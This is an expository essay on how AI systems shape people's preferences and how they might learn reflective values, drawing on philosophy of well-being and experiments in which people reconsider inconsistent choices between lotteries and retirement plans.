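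These effects may fade, as the effect on later choices seems to when a photograph is secretly swapped. But a conversation with an AI system can have lasting effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. This is Bob's example in reverse, and most people would welcome the change. But the study measured beliefs, and researchers have much less evidence about whether AI systems change what people care about over months or years.

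### Making the change itself the target

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should try to govern how preferences change. They call this approach Constructive Alignment. In their view, a person's preferences have several layers, from momentary urges to long-term values. These preferences change over time, and interaction with technology partly shapes them.

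An extension of Carroll and colleagues' model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, and the system's actions from the design of the interaction. For example, the system might choose which video to recommend, while the company decides whether the next one plays automatically. Both choices can affect the user, and separating them makes it easier to see who is responsible.

The system tries to improve the person's well-being as far as it can estimate it, within five constraints:

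- Her urges, goals and values shouldn't come into lasting conflict.
- She should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- The system may move her preferences only a limited distance from where they would otherwise have been.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Unlike ParetoUD, these constraints allow useful influence. The system could persuade Bob to exercise even though his original self objected, as long as the change stayed within the limit.

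The constraints differ in how well they would protect Bob from conversion. The first may not help, because a thoroughly converted Bob could have less inner conflict than one with doubts. The second doesn't help, because it evaluates events by the person's preferences at the end of the period, as Carroll and colleagues' final-preference objective does, and by then Bob approves. The fourth does help, because conspiracy theories are usually false. But Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual errors and exclude moral disagreement, so it wouldn't help Derek, who could know every fact about life as a poet and still change his mind about whether that life is worth living.

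The system therefore relies heavily on the limit on influence. It measures how far a person's preferences are from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention, and adds up the distances over time, so a lasting change counts again at every step. If a user's new love of music puts her 0.1 units from the baseline each day and her total allowance is 5 units, the system uses up the allowance in 50 days, even if she is delighted with the change. The designer can avoid this by choosing another baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might use a human tutor as the baseline, who would also have changed the student. But this means deciding that a tutor's influence is acceptable.

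The same decision comes up when someone is already heading for addiction or violence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate in such cases, and that the system may need to step in. A designer needs a view about which lives are going badly to know when it should. Kanwal and Tran's definition of well-being already contains such a view, since it includes objective aspects of human flourishing as well as satisfied preferences.

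Constructive Alignment therefore still needs a standard of good change, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. Its advantage over a system trained on clicks or thumbs-up ratings is that designers have to state the standard, including their choice of baseline, so other people can dispute it.

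## What does it mean for a preference to survive reflection?

Many philosophers and economists would judge whether a change in someone's preferences is good by her own reflective preferences, the ones she would keep or adopt after scrutinising them while knowing the facts. An observer could then call some of her choices mistakes without relying on anyone else's idea of a good life. But reflection can mean several things, which lead to different verdicts even in a simple case.

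A woman pays $15 a month for an online newspaper. She started a free trial in January and has hardly read the paper since. In March she tried to cancel, got lost in the cancellation screens and gave up. A system that learned from her payments would estimate that the paper is worth at least $15 a month to her.

### Adding the facts

In a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (edited by Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in the best state of mind for choosing. The subscriber's true preference is almost certainly to cancel.

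Harsanyi holds that a person's own wants must be the final test of what is good for her. He thinks it makes sense to say that she wants something bad for her only if we mean that it conflicts with something she wants at a deeper level.

It isn't obvious which state of mind is best for choosing. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose after lunch. Both groups knew what apples and Mars bars are like, so neither lacked information. An observer might trust the choice made after lunch, but people who have just eaten may be bad at imagining hunger.

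The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that relies on a psychological process instead of an ideal reasoner. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he counts a desire as rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Suppose the subscriber dreads the cancellation screens, and she repeatedly pictures the $180 a year she is wasting and the four minutes it would take to stop. If the dread fades, it was irrational, but if it is so ingrained that no fact can shift it, it passes the test even if it seems silly. Harsanyi could object that someone with such a dread is in no state to choose well.

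Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a person's fully informed self would want her actual self to want if she were in her actual self's position. This is less direct than asking what the informed self would want for herself. A woman who knew everything would have no use for a newspaper, but that is no reason for the real woman to cancel her subscription. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus, who knows all the facts, can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, the informed woman would know how much the real one would get out of the newspaper if she started reading it, and might want her to keep it.

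A preference can pass all these tests and still be nasty. Harsanyi allows that some people's true preferences may be sadistic or envious, and he excludes such preferences when he adds up what is good for society. Railton also accepts that cruel or unappealing things might turn out to be good for some people, and he would rather call such things morally bad than deny that they are good for those people.

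### Agreeing with oneself

Other accounts focus less on missing facts than on whether a person's actions, judgements and wishes fit together. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, bases rational choice on considered preferences, which a person shows in both behaviour and attitude and holds after adequate experience and reflection. The subscriber's behaviour and attitude conflict, because she keeps paying for something she says she doesn't want. Until she resolves the conflict, she has no considered preference that an observer could learn.

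In a passage quoted on the blog Crawl Across the Ocean (2009), Gauthier writes that prudence is rational only for people who, on full reflection, prefer to be prudent. On his view, if she still doesn't mind being $180 poorer next year after reflecting fully, she is making no mistake.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, quoted by Infante and colleagues, defines a preference as a person's ranking of options after thinking about "everything she takes to bear" on their value. That ranking may leave out facts she doesn't know. If the subscriber decides to keep the paper because she wrongly believes that cancelling costs $50, her preference is genuine but mistaken. If she has never compared the two options, she has no preference between them, however many months she has paid. Hausman treats self-interested, well-informed and undistorted preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, but he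 doesn't think that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well.

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt drew attention to people's desires about their own desires. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* contrasts two drug addicts. One wishes that his craving didn't move him to act. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The subscriber acts on a desire to avoid tedious menus. If she hates being ruled by that desire, she resembles the unwilling addict. But she may endorse it because she is glad to be someone who doesn't spend her afternoons on menus, even if she feels that way only because she thinks cancelling takes an hour. Frankfurt's test would then approve a preference that Harsanyi's would reject. It also doesn't explain why a desire about a desire should have more authority than any other, since people can be wrong about those too.

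The economist Amartya Sen takes reflection to mean reasoned scrutiny of one's goals as well as the means to them. The subscriber might listen to a friend's arguments, decide that she ought to follow public affairs, and start reading the paper. She would then have a preference that an observer couldn't have found by removing errors from her old ones. Sen and Williams point out that someone under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, and that social conditioning can have a similar effect. If we only remove errors from the desires such a person already has, we may not find a desire for freedom.

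### Asking where the preference came from

In the 1990s the philosopher John Christman added a test based on how a person came to have a desire. Roughly, the desire is her own if she wouldn't have resisted the process that produced it had she paid attention to that process, as long as nothing prevented her from thinking clearly about it.

A preference can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the subscriber signed up on a friend's advice. She might still be paying for any of three reasons.

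| Why she still pays | Would she keep paying if she knew the facts? | Do her actions and wishes agree? | Does she accept how it came about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the paper and doesn't know that her library offers it free | No | Yes | Yes |
| She knows all the facts and wants to cancel, but puts it off every month | Yes | No | Yes |
| She couldn't find the cancel button, began reading to get her money's worth, and now loves the paper | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

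In the last row, the publisher's obstruction has produced a real liking, so a careful interviewer who asked only what she wants now would find nothing wrong. If she considered how the liking came about, she might be grateful that the cancel button was so hard to find, or she might resent it and cancel on principle. The result of Christman's test depends on which of these reactions she has.

But the person who judges the history is also a product of it. Once the conspiracy videos had converted Bob, he would probably approve of how that happened. Christman's requirement of clear thinking helps if the videos damaged Bob's ability to reflect, though less if he reasons as well as before but from different beliefs.

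A bad history doesn't always make a preference worth dropping. A woman whose parents forced her to practise the piano may condemn what they did and still have good reason to keep playing. So an objectionable history seems better treated as a reason to check the preference in other ways than as sufficient reason to reject it.

### Why listen to an informed self?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch challenged the view that a thing is good for a person because she would want it if she were informed. We put a new battery in a watch because we want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, there would be no reason to fix it. Enoch thinks the same is true of desires. If our desires determine what is good for us, we have no reason to correct them, so anyone who wants to correct them must believe they are meant to detect a good that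 doesn't depend on them.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone who wants to know which ice cream a person likes best might have her clean her palate between samples and vary the order in which she tastes them. These precautions make sense even though only her own liking determines which flavour is her favourite.

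This is a good answer for ice cream and for the subscriber, who lacks only a few facts. It is harder to apply to a choice between careers or ways of life, where the relevant facts include what each life is like to live. Sobel himself had argued earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that defining a person's good as what she would want if *fully* informed is unworkable.

One difficulty is that some experiences depend on ignorance. Part of living without news is not knowing what one has missed, and someone who knows all the news can't experience that. A defender might imagine the informed self living each life in turn, forgetting each one before starting the next, and remembering them all at the end. She would still have to compare the memories from a single point of view, which after a thousand lives might have little in common with the subscriber's.

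Even if such a self could exist, it's unclear why anyone should defer to her. The philosopher Connie Rosati made this objection in 1995, arguing, according to a review of her paper (Norlin 1995), that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes a related complaint that the account identifies a person with her current motives, even though these may conflict with her ideals about the kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are also part of a person's motivation. If the subscriber is lazy but wants to be a well-informed citizen, her adviser should take account of both. The adviser still has to decide how much weight to give her ideals against her laziness.

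Railton has a partial answer to these objections, because in his account the informed self only helps to identify what is good. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus approves of them. Railton suggests that if psychologists had a general theory of how desires change with beliefs, they could work out what Lonnie-Plus would want without imagining him. They have no such theory yet. Railton also acknowledges that giving someone the information might disturb what we are trying to measure, and that reflecting on a preference can change it, but he takes this as a reason for caution rather than scepticism.

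### Different routes, different endings

An observer could estimate what a person would want if she were informed by adding facts to her knowledge one at a time and tracking how her desires change. Railton notes that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he calls "a big 'if'".

The statistician Leonard Savage left an unusually clear record of his own reflection. According to Infante and colleagues, he considered two pairs of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Like many people, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which violates his own theory of rational choice. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

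| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so Savage decided to ignore them. On the other 11 tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. He asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched his preference in the second pair from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

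Someone else could start from the second pair and trust her preference for Gamble 4. She would conclude that she is willing to take the risk on those 11 tickets and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. With the same facts as Savage, she would become just as consistent but make the opposite choice on both pairs. A third person might keep the original pattern and reject the theory. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage's reasoning, but they deny that it led to the uniquely correct answer.

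The environment influences which route a person's reflection takes. If the subscriber reflects in the newspaper's own help chat, she will hear about its journalism prizes before anyone mentions her $180. Even an honest AI adviser has to choose the order and wording of the facts, so it can influence the outcome of reflection, much as a shop influences a purchase.

An observer could accept only the preferences that the person would reach by every reasonable route of reflection. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's rule to reflection and, like the original rule, it would give no answer where the results conflict. The subscriber would probably want to cancel a paper she doesn't read whichever route she took, but different routes might lead her to different answers about changing her career.

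Letting the person choose her own route seems to respect her more, but she needs some preference to make that choice. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* raises a similar problem with using preferences to break ties, since something must first determine which preference to use.

*On the limits of idealized values* largely accepts that no endpoint of reflection has special authority. Someone can still make mistakes in pursuing what she already values, and she can decide how far to trust various imagined versions of herself. But she can't defer entirely to the self she would become, because to some extent she has to create that self. This makes it harder to carry out proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI system acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

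### An economist inside the head

Behavioural economists have a practical reason to look for reflective preferences. If people's choices depend on irrelevant details, a government or employer trying to help them needs another guide. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*, want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They judge this by what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Hausman calls the general method preference purification.

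Infante and colleagues test the idea on an ordinary man called Joe, who is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. To find out what Joe really prefers, the cafeteria's director has to know what SuperReasoner would take.

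SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not settle which he should choose, because no known calculation converts health and pleasure into a single correct ranking for Joe. If they don't, SuperReasoner still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever food is at the front of the display, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by following it. His choices, like Joe's, can therefore depend on how the food is arranged.

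If a rational person must have a consistent ranking of everything, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. The director couldn't discover what he would invent, and it would be odd to say that Joe had that preference all along.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification presupposes an "inner rational agent", who always has a consistent answer but is trapped inside a shell of faulty human psychology. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent. There is also no particular reason to expect a complete set of consistent preferences from System 2 alone, the slow, reflective part of the mind that some economists might point to. System 2 seems to have evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and to help when System 1 gets into difficulty.

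Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. Some energy suppliers, for example, sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. They count this as a mistake because price ranks the options independently of anybody's state of mind. The subscriber who never opens her newspaper is in much the same position, because she could have the same life for $15 a month less. If she reads it now and then and enjoys it, her case is closer to the choice between cake and fruit.

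Hausman answered that his view differs from the approach Infante and colleagues criticised, and they acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a fuller defence. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can then describe purified preferences by their structure, without supposing that an agent inside the person reasoned its way to them.

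This removes the inner agent, but it doesn't obviously solve the problem that SuperReasoner exposed. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who already owned a coffee mug typically valued it at $7.12, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. A person with both attitudes could make them consistent by changing either valuation to match the other, or by settling on $5 for both.

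The objection is most damaging to anyone who needs a complete ranking. It is less damaging to Railton, who allows that several options may be equally good for a person. A value learner could accept both points by treating the unread newspaper as a mistake and recording no preference between cake and fruit.

Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. Because the decision can't wait, the doctor may reasonably adjust the answers to fit a standard model and act on the result. They call this regularisation, and they object only if the doctor claims to have discovered what the patient wanted all along. The same could be said of a developer who fits one set of scores to a user's conflicting choices.

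### Opportunity in place of preference

Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, proposed a standard that doesn't require knowing what people prefer. Under his opportunity criterion, it is good for people to be able to get whatever they might want and are willing to pay for. In the simplest case, if menu A contains everything on menu B and more, A offers more opportunity, no matter what the person would pick from either or how inconsistent her choices are.

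The criterion is part of a broader proposal that economists advise citizens rather than a planner who looks after them. According to Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian foundation of economics with a contractarian one, in which economists recommend arrangements that people could agree to for their mutual benefit. Infante and colleagues add that citizens who know their choices depend on context might still want their representatives to respect those choices. Thoma (2020) describes the anti-paternalist ideal that Sugden and his opponents are both trying to preserve. They disagree about whether preferences are still the right way to express it.

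Joe should therefore have both cake and fruit available, and nobody needs to know which he "really" prefers. But under this criterion, every extra option is a gain, even for a shopper who faces so many products that she can't decide and leaves. The criterion also conflicts with some people's considered wishes. A gambler who asks a casino to refuse her entry wants fewer options in the future, and she may want this because she has reflected.

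The subscriber's case poses a different difficulty, because the cancel button was always there. To say that the publisher took away her opportunity to cancel, a defender of the criterion needs a view on how hard an option can be to find before it no longer counts. That takes some psychology, though much less than working out what a perfectly rational version of her would want. A regulator could watch ordinary people try to cancel and count how many succeed.

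An AI assistant could apply the criterion by telling her where the button is and leaving the decision to her. But if she has asked it to manage her subscriptions, it has to either keep paying or cancel, and it can't work out which to do just from knowing that she should have both options.

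## What do people do when asked to reconsider their choices?

Leonard Savage revised one of his choices between Allais's gambles because his choices broke the independence axiom. Under this axiom, tickets that pay the same whichever gamble a person takes shouldn't affect her choice. (This is different from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.) In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same as Savage. They gave 29 people a similar pair of problems, showed each person an argument for choosing the other way, and let them choose again. The most common pattern of choices still broke the axiom.

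*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a second experiment by Slovic and Tversky, in which people read arguments for and against the axiom before choosing. Most people obeyed the axiom in Allais's problem, yet they rated the argument against it as more compelling.

The first experiment was small and its gambles were hypothetical. Humphrey and Kruse repeated it in 2024 with 147 people who could win real money, and Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) report in *Reconsidering mistakes* that this study replicated the original finding. The share of people who broke the axiom was about 41% both before and after they read an argument, although many individuals switched. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who had broken the axiom, and Allais's argument persuaded 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it.

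People can break the axiom in two ways in this problem, and Allais had defended only one. The two were about equally common before the arguments, but afterwards 50 people broke the axiom in the way he defended and only 11 in the other.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

People may accept an argument because an expert is making it. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tried to avoid this by confronting people with rules they had picked themselves. Its 110 participants, mostly students, first saw a series of rules in which coloured circles stood for lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Under the rule for IIA, if a participant chose black from black, grey and white, the experimenters would choose black for them from black and grey. Participants decided whether to have each rule applied or make that choice themselves. They didn't know which lotteries the colours stood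 for, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

Six of the rules were standard axioms, and another six were their opposites. One opposite, for example, would pick grey for someone who had just chosen black over grey. People who were trying to please the experimenters, or who disliked making decisions, should have accepted the opposites too. People accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

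Participants then chose between lotteries in 33 problems that Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. They broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had declined 24%, a difference that chance could explain.

Finally, the participants saw each conflict between their rules and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change neither. In the 468 conflicts with standard rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and changed neither 37% of the time. When they had accepted one of the opposite rules and then broken it, they changed their choices only 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

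The results differed a good deal between rules. In the table, "A mixed with C" means a lottery with some chance of playing A and otherwise playing C. The rows don't add up to exactly 100%, partly because a few people did something else, such as changing their choices but still breaking the rule.

| Rule | What it requires | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
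| Consistency | If you choose A over B once, always do so | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| IIA | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | If you choose A mixed with C over B mixed with C, do the same when D replaces C | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | If you choose A over B, choose A mixed with C over B mixed with C | 34% | 16% | 47% |
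| Dominance | If A gives the better chance of winning at least any given amount, choose A | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit a rule she still accepts. The conflicts people leave unresolved are harder to interpret. Some people were probably tired, since participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though this rise could be chance. In another version of the experiment, which charged people $1 for declining a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%.

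People who leave a conflict between a choice and a rule they accept unresolved don't necessarily stand by the choice. In one dominance problem, the first lottery paid $11 with a chance of 80%, $2 with a chance of 19% and otherwise $1. The second paid $11 with a chance of 61%, $10.25 with a chance of 18% and otherwise $1. For any amount, the first is at least as likely as the second to pay that much or more. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix, 48 people who had accepted the dominance rule chose the second lottery, and only ten of them changed their choice to fit the rule. Most of the others probably hadn't seen what was wrong with their choice.

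### Which violations people disown

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed these data. The original analysis treated each conflict as a separate piece of evidence, so participants with many conflicts counted for more than those with few. The reanalysis gave people equal weight however often they had broken a rule, and compared each rule with its own opposite. People were clearly more likely to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, IIA and transitivity. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see violations of these two rules as mistakes, and that there is no such evidence for the other four.

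For the consistency rule, this may only reflect a lack of data. People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with it, more than for any other rule, but too few had accepted its opposite to allow much of a comparison. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that the other three rules are harder to apply because they involve more complicated lotteries, so people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

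The result for IIA matters most for value learning, because IIA is the condition that decoys and other context effects break. Three of Nielsen and Rehbeck's four tests of it used decoys. People chose between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10. They also chose from menus that added a decoy to these two lotteries, such as a 20% chance of $7, which is clearly worse than the second lottery. People who had accepted IIA as a rule broke it 52 times on the decoy menus, and in 41 of these cases they changed their choices to fit the rule.

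In the fourth test, which Nielsen and Rehbeck describe as a compromise menu, the lottery they added (a 30% chance of $8) was itself the compromise, because it lay between the other two. Anyone who chose it broke no rule, so the 11 violations on this menu are poor evidence about the compromise effect.

Some of the people who broke IIA on the decoy menus would probably have switched without a decoy. About a fifth of those who had accepted IIA broke it on each decoy menu. When the same two lotteries came up twice, 20% of those who had accepted the consistency rule gave different answers for one pair and 35% for another. The comparison is rough because these pairs were deliberately close.

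Bayle and colleagues then tested IIA again online with 451 Americans. By their measure, people in the original experiment had changed their choices to fit IIA in 71% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 17%. In the new experiment, the figures were 21% and 7%. People were still clearly more likely to revise their choices to fit IIA than to fit its opposite, but they left most violations in place. The new participants also seem to have understood the rules less well, since 51% accepted the opposite of IIA, compared with 12% in the original experiment, even though that rule would give them a lottery they had just passed over.

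A different kind of study supports the idea that people abandon some context effects when they think again. Crosetto and Gaudeul, whose work Benjamin and colleagues summarise, let people change their choice at any time within 20 seconds. The attraction effect appeared in their first choices but not in their final ones, although nobody had mentioned a rule.

So people reject at least some of the reversals that a menu produces, and a developer could treat those reversals as errors with more confidence than the choices alone would justify. This doesn't apply to every effect of a menu. These experiments fully stated the chances and prizes, so people could learn nothing about two lotteries from seeing a third. Erna, the polite dinner guest, has a good reason to break IIA and would presumably keep both choices if someone pointed out the conflict.

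Calling a reversal a mistake also doesn't show which option the person prefers, since she can become consistent by changing either choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck count both changes as the same kind of revision, but learning her values would require knowing which change she made.

### Violations that people defend

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, came close to the opposite conclusion with 237 participants in Bonn. They tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, but not IIA. They left out the opposite rules because a sensible rule may look more attractive beside an absurd one. They also let all participants, including those who had declined a rule at the start, reconsider every choice.

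Their lotteries gave people a possible reason to break the rules. A random number from 1 to 100 decided the prizes, and participants could see what both lotteries would pay for each number. In one problem, each lottery paid €30 on 20 numbers, but the first paid €9 on 42 numbers and the second paid €9 on 38. The first was slightly better, so dominance requires choosing it. But the first paid nothing on the 20 numbers where the second paid €30, and a person who would hate to miss out in that way might reasonably take the second.

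On two problems of this kind, 52% of participants violated dominance at least once. Another 112 people saw only a list of each lottery's prizes and their probabilities, and none of them did. The fuller display may have confused people, or it may have shown them something they cared about.

Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if she ends up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the clear cases were intentional. The share was 73% for transitivity and 45% for dominance. They could classify fewer than half of the individual participants. Of those they classified, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake and 52% did so intentionally.

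Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom each team counts. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule, so they left out those most likely to defend breaking it. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell to 43% for transitivity and 13% for dominance. Their broader count can overstate the intentional share by including people who declined a rule because they didn't understand it, broke it, and then changed nothing.

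The two teams also studied different violations of the same rules. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 32 of the 41 violations of transitivity came from a series of choices between one lottery and various amounts of cash. Someone might take $15 over the lottery, but then take the lottery over $15.50. It's hard to think of a reason for that, and people corrected 22 of the 32. Herweg and colleagues used sets of three lotteries in which each choice could spare the person a different regret.

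This suggests that people's willingness to correct a violation depends less on which axiom they broke than on whether they see a reason for breaking it. Humphrey and Kruse's results fit this too, since people mostly gave up the pattern that Allais hadn't defended. A decoy may fall in between. It makes one option easier to defend but gives no reason to prefer that option to its real competitor. People may notice this when they see both choices side by side.

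### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Lotteries with prizes of a few dollars are very different from most decisions that people care about. Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year after age 65. In one version, a student could choose $100,000 a year for certain or an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000, with opportunities to take further risks at age 50.

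The students saw the same choices in several forms. For example, a plan might appear as two 50/50 chances in a row, or as a single list of outcomes with a 25% or 50% chance each. When a student's answers conflicted, she saw both on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. She could then change one answer, both or neither. Students who had ranked plans in a circle (for example, A over B, B over C, and C over A) could put them in order or refuse to.

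Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the whole procedure. The table shows how often they were inconsistent, as a share of the times they could have been.

| Type of inconsistency | First answers | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking plans in a circle | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Choosing differently when two chances in a row become one list | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Choosing differently after turning down a certain income | 13.9% | 14.2% |
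| All conflicts between different forms of a choice | 22.4% | 8.4% |

The third row is the exception. Some students took different risks at 50 depending on whether they had themselves turned down a guaranteed income at 35, and reconsidering didn't reduce this. They may have been comparing their prospects with what they had given up. Benjamin and colleagues tested a theory of this kind. It predicted that such students would take more risks, but about as many became more cautious. The pattern may still reflect something some people care about, though no simple theory explains it.

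Students who changed an answer could say why. In 46% of cases they said they had made a mistake, and in 38% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both replies as support for the axioms. The difference matters for a value learner, because the second reply implies that the procedure changed the preference it was meant to uncover.

The revisions leaned slightly towards riskier investments. But when Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices, they found no clear change in the average student's risk aversion, while the random variation in the answers fell by about 70%. Both results can hold because a drop in random error can itself lead to riskier choices. Suppose a student prefers the riskier of two plans but mistakenly picks the other 30% of the time. If reconsidering cuts her mistakes to 10%, she goes from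 choosing the riskier plan 70% of the time to 90%, even though her risk aversion hasn't changed. In terms of the Boltzmann rule, her β has risen and her values have stayed the same. However, the model treats every departure from a standard theory of risk as an error, so a considered preference for breaking the theory's axioms would also count as one.

Consistent answers don't show that a student has found the right plan for herself. A timid student and a reckless one could both remove every conflict from their answers and still be badly wrong about how they would want to live at 70.

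### Giving way to the experimenter

Showing someone that her answers conflict may itself suggest that she should fix them. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this by also asking students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the conflicting pairs, so the invitation to reconsider alone rarely made them switch. But only the conflicting pairs came with a message saying that the student had chosen one way in one question "but" the other way in another. Benjamin and colleagues admit that "but" hints at a mistake and recommend "and" instead.

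Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules provide a stricter check. In an online experiment with 500 people, they tested the independence axiom and its opposite. People who accepted a rule and then broke it changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, for both the axiom and its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the equal rates partly to careless answers online. Still, changing choices to fit a rule isn't good evidence for that rule if people are just as likely to change them to fit its opposite.

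The same experiment included puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. People who scored below average on them changed their choices to fit the independence axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those who scored higher were about equally likely to do either. Some of the people who changed their choices may therefore have deferred to the axiom without understanding the reason for it.

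### Do the revisions last?

The best evidence comes from the students who returned to Benjamin and colleagues' laboratory for a second session, and it is mixed. In the first session, they ranked plans in a circle an average of 1.1 times in their initial answers and 0.1 times by the end. A few weeks later they started at 0.8, so most of the improvement had disappeared. Other inconsistencies also partly returned, but there were still fewer than at the start of the first session.

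The students' choices became slightly more stable after they reconsidered them. Their first answers in the two sessions agreed 68% of the time, and their reconsidered answers agreed 72% of the time. Most students saw different sums of money in the second session, which might explain some of the disagreement. Among those who saw the same sums, agreement rose from 73% to 78%. Reconsidering therefore seems to have moved people slightly towards the same preferences on both occasions, but more than a fifth of their reconsidered answers still changed within a month, even when the sums were the same.

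Benjamin and colleagues suggest testing whether people's later investments match their reconsidered choices better than their original ones. They had no data on how the students later invested real money.

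## How could an AI system learn the values people hold on reflection?

A record of choices doesn't show what a person would still want after thinking again, so an AI system needs another way to find out. Researchers have proposed that it ask people the same question several times, ask for their reasons, or predict what they would conclude on reflection. Other researchers would stop treating individual preferences as the target.

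### Asking again

The least ambitious method turns the revision experiments into a routine. Suppose an assistant manages a woman's pension and has to choose between a cautious fund and a riskier one. It could proceed like this:

1. Over several days, it asks her to choose between the funds in eight versions. It describes them by their average return or their worst year, preselects one or the other, and includes or leaves out a third fund that is clearly worse than one of them.
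2. It repeats two of the questions unchanged and adds two that have an obviously right answer.
3. It shows her any conflicting answers side by side, mixed with some that agree, without hinting that a conflict is a mistake.
4. She can change either answer, both or neither, and say why. The assistant records which one she changed.
5. A month later, she answers everything again.

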